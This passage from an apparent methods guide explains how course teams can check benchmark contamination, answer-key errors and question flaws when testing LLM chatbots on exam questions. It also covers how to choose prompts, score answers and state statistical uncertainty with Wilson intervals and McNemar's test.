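The quickest way to check whether a question is public is to search for it online. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice questions, automates this. It sends the stem and correct answer to a search engine, and an LLM judges whether the question appears on any of the pages returned. With Google and GPT-5, its verdicts agreed with human searchers 71% of the time. When it reported a match, it was right 86% of the time, but it missed many questions that people had found. A match is therefore good evidence that a question is public, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it isn't. Sixty questions are few enough to search by hand in several engines. Exam questions often turn up on flashcard and tutoring sites, so lecturers should search even if they never published the exam.

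Finding a question online doesn't show that the model memorised it. In the meta-analysis described earlier, the likely availability of questions online explained almost none of the variation in scores. Comparing the model's accuracy on questions from before and after its release is a more direct test. The latest exam in the Spanish study took place on 24 January 2026, after the release of all four models tested. Their accuracy on it was 1.2 to 4.9 percentage points higher than on the 2018–2024 exams, so Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues saw no sign of memorisation. They add that, with only one later exam, they can't separate the effect of less memorisation from that of easier questions.

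This test can also miss contamination. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had an LLM write 1,643 questions from mathematics and physics papers with known publication dates. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after their training data ended. Zhang and colleagues then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of 400 of the papers. The three models tested on these questions scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower after the cutoff. The drop was larger, 3.5 to 5.3 points, on similar questions from an earlier collection of papers. Rewriting the material seems to have hidden the signs of exposure, so a steady score after the cutoff doesn't prove that a model hasn't seen the material before.

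A third test compares each question with a reworded version that requires the same knowledge. A model that has memorised the original should do worse on the new wording. The difficulty is that rewording can make a question harder for everyone. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, found that on one benchmark even clean models did about 21 points worse on the reworded questions. They therefore subtract the gap for a model known to be clean:

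$$\text{corrected gap} = (A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{reworded}})_{\text{tested}} - (A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{reworded}})_{\text{clean}}$$

where $A$ is accuracy. To see whether this works, they applied it to models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. The corrected gap averaged 18.7 points for models trained on the test questions and −1.2 points for models trained only on the benchmark's legitimate training questions. The method failed when the reworded version had leaked instead, giving a gap of −9.1 points. Newly written equivalent questions exposed those models, which scored 33.4 points better on the leaked rewording than on the new questions.

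A course team could use an open model released before the exam was written as its clean baseline, but a small test can reveal only heavy memorisation. Xiao and Cheng could detect gaps of 3.4 to 5.0 points with 3,691 questions across four benchmarks, far more than a course exam has. For most courses, writing new questions will be easier than proving that old ones are clean. A team that can't tell whether its questions are clean should say so. Angulo and colleagues accept "unknown" as a valid entry in their reporting form, and it will often be the honest entry for commercial models whose training data is secret.

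### Checking the answer key

If the answer key is wrong, a model can lose marks for a correct answer. Gema and colleagues checked 100 of MMLU's virology questions and found errors in 57% of them, with a wrong answer key in about a third. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 91% on the questions without errors but 60% on the full sample, which would have made it look poor at virology.

A copy of the answer key can also contain errors. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues collected answers to the Spanish residency exams from two published sources. The sources agreed on 730 of the 773 questions they both covered, and 30 of the 43 disagreements came from the 2017 exam. When all four of the models they tested gave the same answer to a 2017 question, that answer matched the key only 36% of the time, compared with 85% to 93% in every other year. With four options per question, a random key would match about 25%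 of the time.

The models' low agreement with the 2017 answer key pointed to a fault in the source of the key. The researchers excluded 2017 from their main analyses and attributed the problem to "parsing issues", meaning errors in extracting the data, so the official answers may have been fine. The low agreement was informative because it could be compared with other years. On a single exam, it could simply mean that the exam was hard. A course team can compare its own papers in the same way. A sudden drop in agreement on one paper might mean that someone paired the key with a version whose questions were in a different order.

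Most answer-key errors are more scattered than this. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave each question to several strong models and inspected by hand every question where at least one model's answer differed from the official one. They corrected wrong official answers to sound questions and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. In a sample of 300 arithmetic word problems from one benchmark, they corrected 3 answers and removed 27 questions. In one problem, "you" had 14 bags of cookies and the question was how many bags there were, but the official answer was 2.

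Under Gema and colleagues' protocol, reviewers check in order whether the stem is clear and complete, whether the options are clear, whether exactly one option is correct, and whether that option is the one in the key. For an exam that allows several correct options, the reviewer checks the whole set. This order is sensible because a reviewer who starts by asking whether the model or the key is right may overlook that both answers are defensible.

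Reviewing only the questions where the tested model disagrees with the answer key can also bias the key towards the model, because corrections can raise its count of correct answers but never lower it. Suppose a model matches the key on 85 of 100 questions. The team reviews the other 15, finds that the key was wrong and the model right on 5, and raises the score to 90. If the model and the key were both wrong on 3 of the 85 questions that nobody reviewed, the true score is 87. Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses bad questions on which all the models agree with the official answer.

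A few precautions reduce the bias. The team can review a random sample of the agreements along with the disagreements, and hide from the reviewer which answer came from the key. It can use models other than the one under test to flag questions, though models trained on similar text may share mistakes. It should also report the score under both the original and the corrected key, so readers can see how much the corrections changed the score.

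The reviewer should decide from the course's materials. If four models reject an answer that depends on a definition from week five, their agreement is evidence of how the term is used outside the course, and the answer key should stay as it is. The lecturer may decide that the definition is poor, but changing it for the test would remove the kind of error the test is meant to find.

A model that agrees with a wrong answer key may have memorised it. On MMLU's law and formal logic questions, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest memorisation as a possible explanation, since knowledge of the subject should have led the models to disagree with the wrong answers.

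### Writing flaws and answers that the options give away

A badly written question may measure the wrong thing even if its answer key is correct. For BenchMarker, Balepur and colleagues used a 19-rule rubric that researchers had developed for nursing exams. It covers, for example, whether the stem states the whole problem, whether every distractor is plausible, whether the options are of similar length, and whether the correct answer repeats words from the stem. It also discourages negative stems and "all of the above". Under the rubric, a question that breaks two or more rules is unacceptable. Ten models averaged 75% on such questions and 83% on the rest, so poor wording may account for some apparent gaps in knowledge.

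Some flaws let a test-taker find the answer without reading the question. Researchers look for these flaws by hiding the question and showing only the options. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) did this with four LLMs and three sets of questions in *Artifacts or Abduction*. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, the model beat a baseline that always chose the most common answer, by up to 33 points.

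BenchMarker adds a check on how the model got there:

1. Give the model the options without the stem. Ask it to choose one, explain the choice and guess the missing question.
2. Repeat this with other models and take the majority answer. BenchMarker used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.
3. If the majority answer is wrong, the question passes.
4. If it is right, compare the guessed question with the real one. The question passes if they mean the same, or if someone who could answer the guessed question could probably answer the real one too.
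5. Otherwise, flag the question as having a possible shortcut.

In one example from Balepur and colleagues, the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, a shortcut that requires no relevant knowledge. Or it might notice that the other three are hard to recycle, infer that the question is about recycling, and choose the soda can for that reason. Balepur and colleagues consider this second strategy mostly harmless because the model has used the knowledge the question was meant to test.

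The audit covered 12 public benchmarks, using up to 1,000 questions from each. The last column counts only the questions that the models solved from the options without inferring the real question.

| Benchmark | Origin of the questions | Found online | Two or more writing flaws | Solved from options alone | Possible shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Student exams | 17% | 44% | 22% | 20% |
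| ARC | Student exams | 38% | 43% | 55% | 6% |
| MMLU | Student exams | 45% | 64% | 49% | 9% |
| SAT | Student exams | 24% | 25% | 38% | 21% |
| CommonsenseQA | Crowdworkers | 6% | 96% | 14% | 4% |
| OpenBookQA | Crowdworkers | 4% | 90% | 51% | 21% |
| PIQA | Crowdworkers | 5% | 92% | 88% | 20% |
| QASC | Crowdworkers | 6% | 97% | 13% | 4% |
| SocialIQA | Crowdworkers | 0% | 95% | 52% | 23% |
| HellaSwag | Written by a model | 0% | 100% | 84% | 14% |
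| SuperGPQA | Experts with a model | 6% | 77% | 27% | 10% |
| TruthfulQA | The benchmark's creators | 47% | 97% | 83% | 6% |

Exam questions written by educators had fewer writing flaws but were more often online. Models solved 83% of TruthfulQA's questions from the options alone, but only 6% remained as possible shortcuts after accounting for cases where the models could infer the question from the options.

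Some of the remaining questions flagged as shortcuts are probably lucky guesses. AQuA's mathematics questions have five options, so random guessing would get 20% right, and the models got only 22%. A model that picks the right number by luck will rarely also guess the question correctly, so BenchMarker counts its answer as a shortcut. Before rewriting any questions, a course team should compare its own result with the chance rate and repeat the test with the options in a different order.

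Even when the options contain a shortcut, a model that also sees the stem may not use it. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested 12 models on a set of 820 questions built to detect this and found that none relied on such shortcuts. In the BenchMarker audit, removing questions with possible shortcuts left the ranking of ten models unchanged, while removing those with two or more writing flaws moved some models by up to two places. For most course teams, unclear wording deserves more attention than shortcuts. Teams can also remove the help that options give by having the model answer without them and then matching its answer to the key.

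The BenchMarker judges are less dependable on the kind of exam a lecturer would use them to check. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with 86% of 4,123 existing human judgements about writing flaws in higher-education questions. A judge that never reported a flaw would have agreed with 93%, because most of the judgements were "no flaw". The toolkit can list questions for a person to review, but that person should decide which ones to remove.

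Having a model fix the questions is even riskier. When Balepur and colleagues asked three models to fix the writing flaws in TruthfulQA, the share of questions with two or more flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%. But the models introduced a new flaw into 56% to 68% of the questions.

### One flawed question through the four checks

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU for which LLMs wrote extra distractors. One of its physics questions asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. For example, if an element emits one alpha particle, which lowers the atomic number by two, and two beta-minus particles, which each raise it by one, its atomic number stays the same. The keyed answer to the MMLU-Pro question is "zero", but one of the added distractors is "does not change", which means the same thing and is therefore also correct.

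In a nuclear physics course, a question about how beta decay changes the atomic number belongs in the grid cell for calculations on radioactive decay. If the lecturer writes "beta" and students know that it means beta-minus, the team should keep that wording, even though beta-plus decay would lower the atomic number instead of raising it.

The question does not count as unseen because the benchmark is public. The team can write a new version with two alpha particles and three beta-minus particles, which changes the atomic number by −4 + 3 = −1. The template is still familiar, but a model that has only memorised "zero" will get the new version wrong.

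Checking the answer key reveals the fault in the original question. Balepur and colleagues report that some models choose "zero" and others choose "does not change", which mean the same thing. Changing the key from one to the other would unfairly penalize different models, so the distractor has to be removed.

The original also breaks the rubric's rule that a question should have one best answer, because two of its options are equivalent. Someone who saw only the options might rule out both, including the keyed one, because they can't both be right. Better distractors for the new version come from mistakes students make. A student who ignores the beta particles would choose "decreases by four", one who ignores the alpha particles would choose "increases by three", and one who gives the beta particles the wrong sign would choose "decreases by seven". The team should then run the choices-only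 test on the new options, since the rewrite may have introduced a new cue.

If the lecturer drops the question instead, its replacement should come from the same cell of the grid. Figure and calculation questions can be flawed in more ways, so a team that removes flawed questions without replacing them may end up with an easier exam than the one its students sit.

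## Running the test, scoring the answers and stating the uncertainty

After choosing the questions and checking the answer key, a course team must decide which system to test, how to prompt it and how to score its answers. The prompt and the scoring rule can affect the result more than the choice of model does. On one set of 70 questions, GPT-5.2 scored from under 60% to 96%, depending on these two choices.

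### The Hannover test

Stamatakis, Gavali and colleagues wrote those 70 questions for *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students* (2026). The questions are for a university course on interactive visual data analysis, which teaches methods for exploring data through graphics. They picked the subject because models had probably seen little of it in training. One researcher wrote each question from the lecture slides and a second reviewed it. Every question has four options, and the number of correct ones varies, so a model has to judge each option separately.

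The test covered GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI and two small models that can run on a university's own hardware, Mistral-7B and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered all 70 questions with each of 12 prompts. The prompts combined three personas (none, a student or a professor) with two yes-or-no choices: whether to ask for an explanation, and whether to include text from the slides the question was based on.

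The first figure in each table cell is the option-level accuracy, the percentage of individual options marked correctly. The second is the fully correct rate, the percentage of questions with all four options marked correctly.

| Model | Six prompts without slides | Six prompts with slides | All 12 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.5 / 29.3 | 64.9 / 22.6 | 69.2 / 26.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | 79.3 / 41.2 | 71.2 / 35.0 | 75.2 / 38.1 |
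| GPT-4o | 83.5 / 53.6 | 90.3 / 69.0 | 86.9 / 61.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.3 / 58.1 | 95.1 / 84.5 | 91.2 / 71.3 |

The slides helped both GPT models a lot and made Mistral-7B worse under every persona, with or without an explanation. Stamatakis and colleagues suggest that the longer input made it harder for Mistral-7B to find the relevant information. They see no systematic pattern for the DeepSeek model, but its option-level accuracy also fell in all six comparisons. The gain for the GPT models is probably close to a best case, because the researchers supplied the exact slides from which they had written each question, and a student who pastes in the wrong lecture would gain less.

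Giving GPT-5.2 a persona hardly changed its fully correct rate, which averaged 71.1% with no persona, 70.7% as a student and 72.1% as a professor. Asking for an explanation raised the score under some prompts and lowered it under others.

Stamatakis and colleagues also compared the models' errors with those of up to 36 students who had answered the questions during the course. When the GPT models were wrong, they chose the students' most common wrong answer a little over half the time, compared with about a quarter for the small models. This is a problem for students who use a model to check their answers, because the better models' errors were more likely to match their own.

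One question defeated every model under every prompt, 48 attempts in all. It may simply be hard, or its key may be wrong.

### Testing the system that students use

The Hannover researchers used the GPT models through OpenAI's API, which lets software send questions to a model. This is convenient and gives the tester more control, but most students use the chat website or app, where the company adds its own instructions and settings. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared the two routes for seven systems on nine benchmarks. All seven did worse in the chat interface, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. On one benchmark, GPT 5.4 Thinking lost 19 points. The ranking of the systems also changed, with a correlation of 0.52 between the two rankings (1 would mean they were identical). A team that wants to advise students on the ChatGPT app should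 test the app, even if someone has to paste in the questions by hand.

A model can share a well-known model's name and be much less accurate. The "DeepSeek-R1" in the Hannover test is a small, 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to imitate the full DeepSeek-R1. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested both models on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. The full model got 97.7% right and the small one 56.7%. The Hannover result is therefore weak evidence of how students would fare with DeepSeek's own chatbot.

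A model's settings can also affect its accuracy. Ku turned off the "thinking" phase, in which a model works through a problem before answering, for the two models that allowed it. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 95.5%, which means it made almost four times as many errors, and Claude Opus 4's fell from 97.9% to 95.4%. *Comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4o*, which used a Polish gastroenterology exam, ran GPT-5 with thinking on and GPT-4o in standard mode. That may be how people use the two products, but the test can't separate the effect of the newer model from the effect of the setting.

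A product can also give different results at different times under the same name. *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* tested GPT-4 twice on the same 191 medical licensing questions. The model answered 168 correctly in June 2023 and 179 in December 2024. Besides the version and the date, a team should record the subscription plan and the thinking setting. It should also finish the whole test within a few days and save every reply in full, so that someone can mark them again later.

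Web search should be on during the test if students will have it on. The score then depends partly on what was online that day, so results with and without search shouldn't be averaged together.

The team should normally start a new chat for each question, as the UK neurology study did, and switch off any memory of earlier chats. In *Comparative Performance of ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5*, a test on a diabetology exam, each model instead answered 120 questions in one continuous conversation. If the team expects that students may paste in a whole problem sheet at once, it can test this as a separate condition.

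Students almost never change a model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, so the tester should leave it at the default. Researchers sometimes set it to zero to make answers repeatable, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this because it can change the score. Suppose a model answers two questions with two options each, and picks the right option 60% of the time on the first and 40% of the time on the second. Its average score at normal settings is 50%. At a temperature of zero it always gives its most likely answer, so it always gets the first question right and the second wrong. The average is still 50%, but the score now depends more on which questions are in the test. If both questions were like the first, the model would score 100% at a temperature of zero, while students using normal settings would get the right answer only 60% of the time.

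### Fixing the prompt and the order of the options

The prompt should resemble what students type. The Hannover prompts were more structured, with separate parts for the persona, task, output format and background material. For the GPT models, the only part that clearly mattered was the slides, so a team might reasonably test two plain prompts, one with course material and one without.

Other recent tests suggest that prompt wording matters less than people often assume, at least for strong models. Ku tried a bare question, a prompt describing an expert tutor with a method to follow, and an instruction to reply with only a letter. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% on the 1,037 questions with all three. *Closed-Source vs. Open-Weights Language Models* (Jati, Indrihapsari and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o with five prompts on 148 questions in subjects from science to literature. The model's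 accuracy ranged from 83.1% to 89.2%, a spread that chance could easily explain.

Small tests can make the choice of prompt look important when it isn't. On a single law school test of 77 questions, one of Ku's small models scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% with the three prompts, a statistically significant difference. On the 1,037 questions, it scored 63.2%, 61.7% and 62.7%.

This is why a team should choose its prompt before seeing any results. If it tries 12 prompts and reports only the best score, that score will usually be too high, because the best prompt probably benefited from luck as well as good wording. This seems to have happened in the Hannover study, although the researchers reported all 12 prompts. They took the DeepSeek model's best prompt, which had given 45.7% fully correct answers, and reordered the options so that each one appeared in every position. Random sampling was switched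 off, so only the order changed. The model scored 37.1%, 40.0% and 37.1% in the three new orders. Its average over all the prompts without slides was 41.2%, so the best prompt probably had no real advantage. Mistral-7B's fully correct rate varied between 25.7% and 32.9% across the four orders.

Stamatakis and colleagues didn't rotate the answer options for the GPT models, but Ku's results suggest that strong models would have been steadier. When Ku shuffled the options, GPT-5 went from right to wrong on three of the 1,037 questions and from wrong to right on two. For the two small models, between a quarter and a third of the answers switched between right and wrong, in almost equal numbers each way, so their total scores barely changed. This suggests that they were often guessing rather than favouring a particular letter.

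A course team can keep the exam's original order for its main run and shuffle the options in any further runs. *Performance of Large Language Models on the Brazilian National Medical Education Examination* used a stricter design of five runs, each with the questions and options in a new order. Options such as "both A and B" need rewriting before shuffling.

### Reading the answer off the reply

Chatbots reply to multiple-choice questions in prose, so a marking program that searches the reply for a letter can easily pick the wrong one. For example, if the reply is "C is correct, although many students choose D", a program that takes the last letter would record the answer as D.

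*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such errors happen. It compared people's readings of 1,000 replies from eight small models with the readings of automatic methods. Its agreement score is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| How the prompt asked for the answer | Matching 18 text patterns | An LLM trained to extract answers | Two human readers |
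|---|---|---|---|
| In a fixed format | 97.9 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| In any form | 90.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| After step-by-step reasoning | 84.3 | 89.7 | 97.0 |

A fixed format makes marking much more reliable, but it can make the answers worse if it stops a model from reasoning first. On science and mathematics questions, the small models scored about 2.5 points higher when they could answer freely. Ku's result with the letter-only prompt suggests that models that reason before they reply largely avoid this loss. For other models, a sensible compromise is to allow a free-form answer but ask for a final line in a fixed format.

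Some replies have no clear answer to extract. In one example from Molfese and colleagues, the model's reasoning supported option A, that most Venus figurines come from Europe, but its reply ended with "Answer: B. Africa". Human readers marked such replies as invalid, but the extraction models usually didn't. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 replies whose reasoning contradicted the final answer, and the better extractor flagged only 1.9% of them. When replies deliberately chose no option, the extractors sometimes solved the question themselves and credited the model with the answer.

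Such contradictions are probably rarer in current large models than in the ones tested here, which had at most eight billion parameters. Still, a course team, unlike benchmark developers, can have a person check every reply, since seventy replies take perhaps an hour or two to read. The team should decide beforehand how to score contradictory or missing answers. Counting them as wrong makes sense, because a student would not have received a usable answer, but the report should state how many there were.

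### Partial credit and all-or-nothing scoring

For questions with several correct options, the scoring rule can change the result more than the model does. Suppose that options A and C of a question are correct and B and D are not. Here is how three rules would treat different answers:

| Options the model marks as correct | Options judged correctly | Fully correct | Matches any keyed option |
|---|---|---|---|
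| A and C | 4 of 4 | Yes | Yes |
| A | 3 of 4 | No | Yes |
| A, B and C | 3 of 4 | No | Yes |
| A and B | 2 of 4 | No | Yes |
| None | 2 of 4 | No | No |
| B and D | 0 of 4 | No | No |

The last column is the lenient rule that the Bologna study, described earlier, used for its questions with several keyed answers. Under option-level scoring, a model that marks nothing at all still gets half the credit here. Marking each option true or false at random gives 50% on average, whereas the chance of getting all four right is

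$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = 6.25\%$$

An option-level score of 65%, which is what Mistral-7B managed with slides, is therefore much less impressive than 65% fully correct would be.

Even at high accuracy, small error rates on single options add up over a whole question. If a model judges each option correctly with probability $a$ and its errors are independent, it gets all four right with probability $a^4$. GPT-5.2 judged 91.2% of options correctly, so it would be expected to get about 69% of questions fully right (0.912⁴), close to the 71.3% that Stamatakis and colleagues report. The same result can therefore be accurately reported as 91% of options right or more than a quarter of questions wrong.

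Option-level scoring raises scores even on questions with one correct answer. On a four-option question, a model that picks the wrong option makes two errors, because it accepts a false option and rejects the true one, but it still gets credit for the other two options. An ordinary score of 80% would become 90%. Readers should check which rule each study used before comparing their percentages.

Option-level accuracy matters more for a student who asks about one option at a time, while the fully correct rate matters more for one who copies or checks a whole answer. Reporting both requires no extra testing. Negative marking is a separate choice and is most useful for studying whether a model leaves a question blank when its answer would probably be wrong.

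Reporting both scores also lets readers catch mistakes. The Hannover results for GPT-5.2 with the student persona, no explanation and no slides give 87.9% of options correct and 50.0% of questions fully correct. These figures can't both be right, because if 35 of the 70 questions contained an error, at least 35 of the 280 options were wrong, and the option-level score could be at most 87.5%. The study's error-matching figure for the same prompt is consistent with 28 missed questions, so the 50.0% should probably be 60.0%. That correction would raise GPT-5.2's overall average from 71.3% to 72.1% and would not change the conclusions.

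### How precise is the score?

With its best prompt, GPT-5.2 answered 61 of the 70 questions in the Hannover test fully correctly, or 87.1%. Another 70 questions from the same lectures would have given a slightly different score, and a 95% confidence interval describes this uncertainty. If researchers repeated the test many times with new questions and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's accuracy on all questions of that kind.

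The textbook formula for a proportion $p$ from $n$ questions is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This works well for thousands of questions and badly for a few dozen. For 28 correct answers out of 31, it gives 80% to 101%. For a perfect score it gives an interval with no width at all, as though 10 correct answers out of 10 proved that the model never errs. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that such intervals are usually too narrow for small tests. They recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which statisticians have used since 1927:

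$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The Wilson formula pulls the estimate slightly towards 50%, and its interval always stays between 0% and 100%. Free statistics software computes it in one line. In simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), Wilson intervals from 15 questions contained the true value 96% of the time, close to the intended 95%. Intervals based on the *t* distribution, another common textbook method, contained it only 72% of the time.

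For 61 out of 70, $p$ is 0.871 and $z^2/n$ is 0.055. The centre of the interval comes out at 85.2% and the half-width at 7.9 points, so the interval runs from about 77% to 93%. Some other results show how slowly the interval narrows:

| Correct answers | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 28 of 31 | 90.3% | 75–97% |
| 54 of 60 | 90.0% | 80–95% |
| 61 of 70 | 87.1% | 77–93% |
| 90 of 100 | 90.0% | 83–94% |
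| 450 of 500 | 90.0% | 87–92% |

The tests in the biomedical meta-analysis described earlier had a median of 31 questions. A model that scores 90% on a test that small could have a true accuracy of 75%.

To plan a test, one can turn the textbook formula round. The number of questions needed for a margin of $h$ is roughly

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{h^2}$$

At an accuracy of about 90%, a team needs 385 questions for a margin of error of 3 points and 139 for a margin of 5 points. Few courses have that many good unpublished questions. The team can pool several years of papers, but it will often have to accept a wide interval and allow for it when making a decision. To be confident that a model is at least 90% accurate on the course, the team needs the lower end of the interval to reach 90%, which takes 68 correct answers out of 70.

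Even a model that answers all 60 questions in a test correctly might have an error rate of about 1 in 20. A model with an error rate of $e$ gets 60 questions right in a row with probability $(1-e)^{60}$, which stays above 5% until $e$ reaches 4.9%. After $n$ correct answers and no errors, the highest plausible error rate is approximately $3/n$.

These formulas assume that the questions are independent. If five questions concern the same patient or diagram, a model that misreads it may get all five wrong. Miller found that allowing for such groups more than tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark. In the extreme case where the answers within each group are all right or all wrong, 70 questions in groups of seven would give only as much information as ten independent questions. Options within a question may also be related, so an interval for the Hannover test's option-level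 score should be based on its 70 question scores, each out of four, rather than on its 280 separate options.

An interval of this kind is unnecessary when the team has tested every question it wants to draw conclusions about. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are all public. Similarly, if a course has a fixed bank of 60 practice questions, students will use the chatbot only on those, and the team has tested all 60, the only remaining uncertainty is whether the model would give the same answers again. If the team wants to draw conclusions about next year's exam, it needs the interval again. However, the interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling questions. A faulty answer key or leaked questions can shift the score substantially without widening the interval.

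### What repeated runs add

Stamatakis and colleagues repeated one prompt ten times for each of the two small models, with random sampling switched on. The standard deviation of the fully correct rate was 2.4 points for Mistral-7B and 3.0 for the DeepSeek model. They didn't repeat the test for the GPT models, so we can't tell from their study how much those scores vary between runs.

Larger models' total scores often change little between runs. In *Performance of deepseek-R1 and ChatGPT-5.4 thinking*, which used a Chinese exam for laboratory professionals, DeepSeek-R1 took one of the exam papers three times and got 906, 906 and 909 of 972 questions right. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) found standard deviations of less than 0.6 points over five runs. A model can give the same wrong answer every time, and the paper warns against confusing low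 variability with correctness.

It is tempting to count every answer. Five runs of 100 questions give 500 answers, and if 450 are right, the Wilson formula with $n = 500$ gives 87–92%. But the test still covers only 100 questions, and if they happen to be easy ones, running them again won't reveal it. The right interval is much closer to the 83–94% for a single run. Miller separates the two sources of uncertainty. With $n$ questions and $K$ runs, the variance of the average score is

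$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{variance between questions} + \frac{\text{average variance between runs}}{K}\right)$$

Running the test more times reduces only the variance between runs. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a second run cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. The gain is smaller for a strong model that nearly always repeats its answers, because its scores already vary little between runs.

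Repeating the test is nevertheless useful for finding out which answers change. Jati and colleagues measured this for each question as the share of runs that gave the most common answer, so a model that chooses B in four runs out of five gets 0.8. Their figures are hard to interpret, though, because with the plain prompt GPT-4o averaged 0.69 on this measure but was 86.5% accurate. That is impossible if accuracy is the average over all the runs, since the right answer to a question can't appear more often than the most common one.

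Taking the majority answer over several runs, by contrast, changes the system under test. Ku had each model answer five times and concluded that the strongest models' errors are too consistent for voting to fix. That fits the results of the 77-question test, but on the 1,037 questions, majority voting corrected 18 of the about 28 errors in GPT-5's first answers without making any right answer wrong. A student who asks once doesn't get this benefit, so the average over single runs is a better guide to what students will see. Three to five runs should be enough for most courses, and a team with time to spare would gain more from writing more questions than from adding runs.

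### Comparing two models on the same questions

To find out which of two chatbots is better for its course, a team can give both the same questions and compare their results with McNemar's test. The test uses only the questions that one chatbot got right and the other got wrong, because the rest don't help to separate them. Checking whether the chatbots' confidence intervals overlap wastes information, because it doesn't compare their answers question by question.

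Let $b$ be the number that only model A got right and $c$ the number that only model B got right. If the models are equally good, each of these questions is as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The test asks how often fair coins would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed:

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

(If $b$ and $c$ are equal, $p$ is simply 1.) For larger counts there is a common approximation, and *Accuracy of General-Use Multimodal AI Platforms for Pell and Gregory Classification* provides a worked case from dentistry. ChatGPT and Grok each classified 94 X-rays of wisdom teeth. ChatGPT alone was right on 12 and Grok alone on 10, which gives

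$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|12-10|-1)^2}{12+10} = 0.045$$

and a *p*-value of 0.83, so the data provide no evidence that either was better.

The two totals are not enough to run this test. In *Performance of Large Language Models in the Japanese Public Health Nurse*, a study of a national licensing exam, GPT-4o got 94 of 110 questions right and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 102, which the study reports as no significant difference. If Gemini had got the same 94 questions right plus eight more, the *p*-value would have been 0.008. If GPT-4o alone had been right on 4 questions and Gemini alone on 12, the totals would have been the same but the *p*-value would have been 0.08. Researchers should therefore publish the result for every question, or at least $b$ and $c$.

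Sometimes the totals alone are enough to judge whether chance explains a difference. With the student persona and an explanation, GPT-5.2 got 43 Hannover questions fully right without slides and 61 with them. It missed only nine questions with the slides, so at most nine can have gone from right to wrong, and in that case 27 went from wrong to right. Even this least favourable split gives a *p*-value of about 0.005, so chance is a poor explanation for the improvement.

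Detecting smaller differences usually takes far more questions than a course has. One of Ku's small models did better with shuffled options on the 77-question test, by 15 questions to 6, which is close to the usual 5% threshold for significance. On the larger set, the split was 129 to 130. Miller estimates that reliably detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes about 969 questions, under assumptions that suit a typical benchmark. Repeated runs help more when comparing models than when estimating a single score, because comparing the models question by question already removes much of the variation in difficulty. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one run to ten reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. With several runs per question, the team should compare the models' average scores on each question instead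 of entering every answer in McNemar's test.

The more comparisons a team makes, the more differences it should expect to find by chance. Twelve prompts can be paired in 66 ways, and at the 5% threshold about three of those pairs would look different even if all the prompts were equally good. It is better to choose one or two comparisons in advance. When two models score 61 and 63 out of 70, the team can reasonably choose between them on price, privacy or which one students can already use.

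## Testing whether the score holds when the question format changes

Students mostly ask chatbots open questions, and a multiple-choice exam doesn't test how well a model answers those. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) estimate that only 7.2% of the queries in a ChatGPT collection ask the model to evaluate or compare answers. Nearly all ask for free text.

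A course team can test whether its score holds in another format by asking the same questions in that format. Here are three format changes, applied to an example question from Balepur and colleagues: "Heat, light, and sound are all different forms of what?"

| Version | Options the model sees | What earns the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Fuel, energy, matter, electricity | Energy |
| Options removed | None | "Energy", or words that mean the same |
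| Correct option replaced | Fuel, none of the other answers, matter, electricity | None of the other answers |
| Only wrong options | Fuel, matter, electricity | Objecting that none is right, or answering "energy" anyway |

### Removing the options

Without options, the model has to write its own answer, called a free response. This test is the closest of the three to what students do, but it is harder to mark because a program that looks for one exact phrase would reject many correct answers.

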